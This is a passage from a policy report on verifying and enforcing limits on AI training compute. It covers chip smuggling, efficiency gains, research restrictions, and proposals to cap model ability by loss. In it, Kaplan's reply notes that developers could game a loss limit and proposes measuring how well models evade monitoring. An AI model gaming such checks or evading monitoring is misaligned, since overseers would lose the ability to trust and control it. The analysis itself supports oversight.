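| 3-fold | Early 2028 | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |
| 10-fold | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 20-fold | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 | Late 2028 |

The slowest rate of efficiency gain comes from Patel and Han's small experiments. The usual estimate for pre-training is threefold a year, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts 20-fold a year for abilities that other models already have. A cluster of fewer than 1,000 H100s would be hard to find from its physical traces, so satellites and electricity data would remain useful for about one year at the fastest of these rates, three years at the middle rate and nearly eight at the slowest. The later dates are much less reliable, because no one knows how long any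 of these rates can continue.

The dates would be earlier if a dangerous ability initially required less computing. If 3 × 10^25 operations were enough, the required cluster would already be just under 10,000 H100s.

Lowering the limit on training runs would mean inspecting small clusters sooner. MIRI's draft has this drawback from the start, because a 90-day run at the draft's limit needs only about 330 H100s. Enforcement would therefore depend much more on registers, sales records and informants than on satellites.

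Efficiency gains also weaken denial, because they eventually let a country with few chips reach any fixed level of AI capability. So far they have done little to reduce bargaining pressure, because developers still want every chip they can get.

### Comparing the channels

In the table below, a channel has a serious effect once it could by itself supply the computing power for a forbidden training run of 10^26 operations. For efficiency gains, the date is when 1,000 H100s could produce an equally capable model.

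| Channel | What it mainly weakens | Size now | Serious effect | Confidence | What would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese production | Denial and bargaining pressure | 880,000 H100e from Huawei in 2026 | Already | High | China's consent to factory monitoring, or a ban on servicing foreign chipmaking machines |
| Smuggled chips | Verification | 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Already, if one owner controls 33,000 H100e | Moderate | Evidence of who holds the chips |
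| Licensed sales | Denial | About 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | Within months, if Beijing admits them | Moderate | A decision in Washington or Beijing |
| Rented computing power | Denial | Unknown | Probably already, though less likely after February 2027 | Low | How many licences the US grants and how well operators check customers |
| Efficiency gains | Verification | Need falls 3- to 20-fold a year | Early 2028 to early 2030 | Low | New measurements, or automated AI research |

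The channels make one another worse. If efficiency triples over the next year, a hidden cluster of 11,000 H100e could then do what takes 33,000 today. Efficiency gains therefore make every uncounted chip more dangerous, including chips that are harmless now because their owners have too few.

### Restricting research and acting early

Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on chips can't last unless members also restrict research that makes training more efficient. They propose banning or supervising work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips, while allowing research on uses such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would approve only listed techniques for monitored training runs, so a new method in one of those runs would be evidence of forbidden research.

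If restrictions reduced the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.57-fold, the required cluster would fall below 1,000 H100s in late 2034 instead of early 2030. But one discovery could cancel much of that delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing power needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

Enforcement would rely on interviews with researchers, records of where they work and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Monitoring that few people is conceivable. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small group could work on a new approach with ordinary computers.

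The restrictions would also be hard to define, because much of the past efficiency gain came from better training data, and selecting good text for a model is similar to ordinary work on search engines or archives. The United States has restricted nuclear information since 1946, even when private citizens produce it, but its Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates free speech. AI research is also far more widely known than nuclear weapons design was in 1946. Restrictions could probably slow large, open research programmes but would be much less effective against small, secret ones.

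The case for acting early is stronger. With each year of delay, inspectors would have to trace hundreds of thousands more H100e and find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state data centres exist yet, but expect governments to have more reason to build them as AI becomes more important. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, members would also have to control who runs it.

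The limit of 10^24 operations would forbid training runs on the scale of many existing models. If it took effect early, developers would have to give up useful products as well as dangerous ones before the danger was certain. The draft therefore includes a staged version that starts with openness and confidence-building measures. Registering chips early is especially valuable because the record would be useful whatever limit members later agreed on.

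### Limiting ability instead of computing power

A limit on what models can do would not become outdated as methods improve. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits for superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each threshold only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

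Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, then

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower figure is better. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

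Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The measure covers only pre-training, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general ability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss set between those two values would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

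Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to manipulate. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the finished model. 凤凰网科技 reports that this would cost almost nothing. Each company also measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so an agreement would need a common test that no developer had used for training.

Finally, a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time under a limit to find better training methods. A limit on loss would then leave much of the efficiency problem unsolved.

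Kaplan proposes measuring three other things: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic had already published figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how the company divides its computing power among uses. Such records could help inspectors connect a cluster to the models it produces.

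These measures suit an agreement better than loss alone, but tests of ability have drawbacks. Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability directly, but chose computing power because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time a test shows that a model exceeds the limit, the model already exists and someone could copy it.

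Tests also require access to the model, so they can't reveal one that a company or government has trained in secret. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips are and what they are used for. Kaplan does not dismiss tracking chips, and says computing power may still be the most important resource in AI development.
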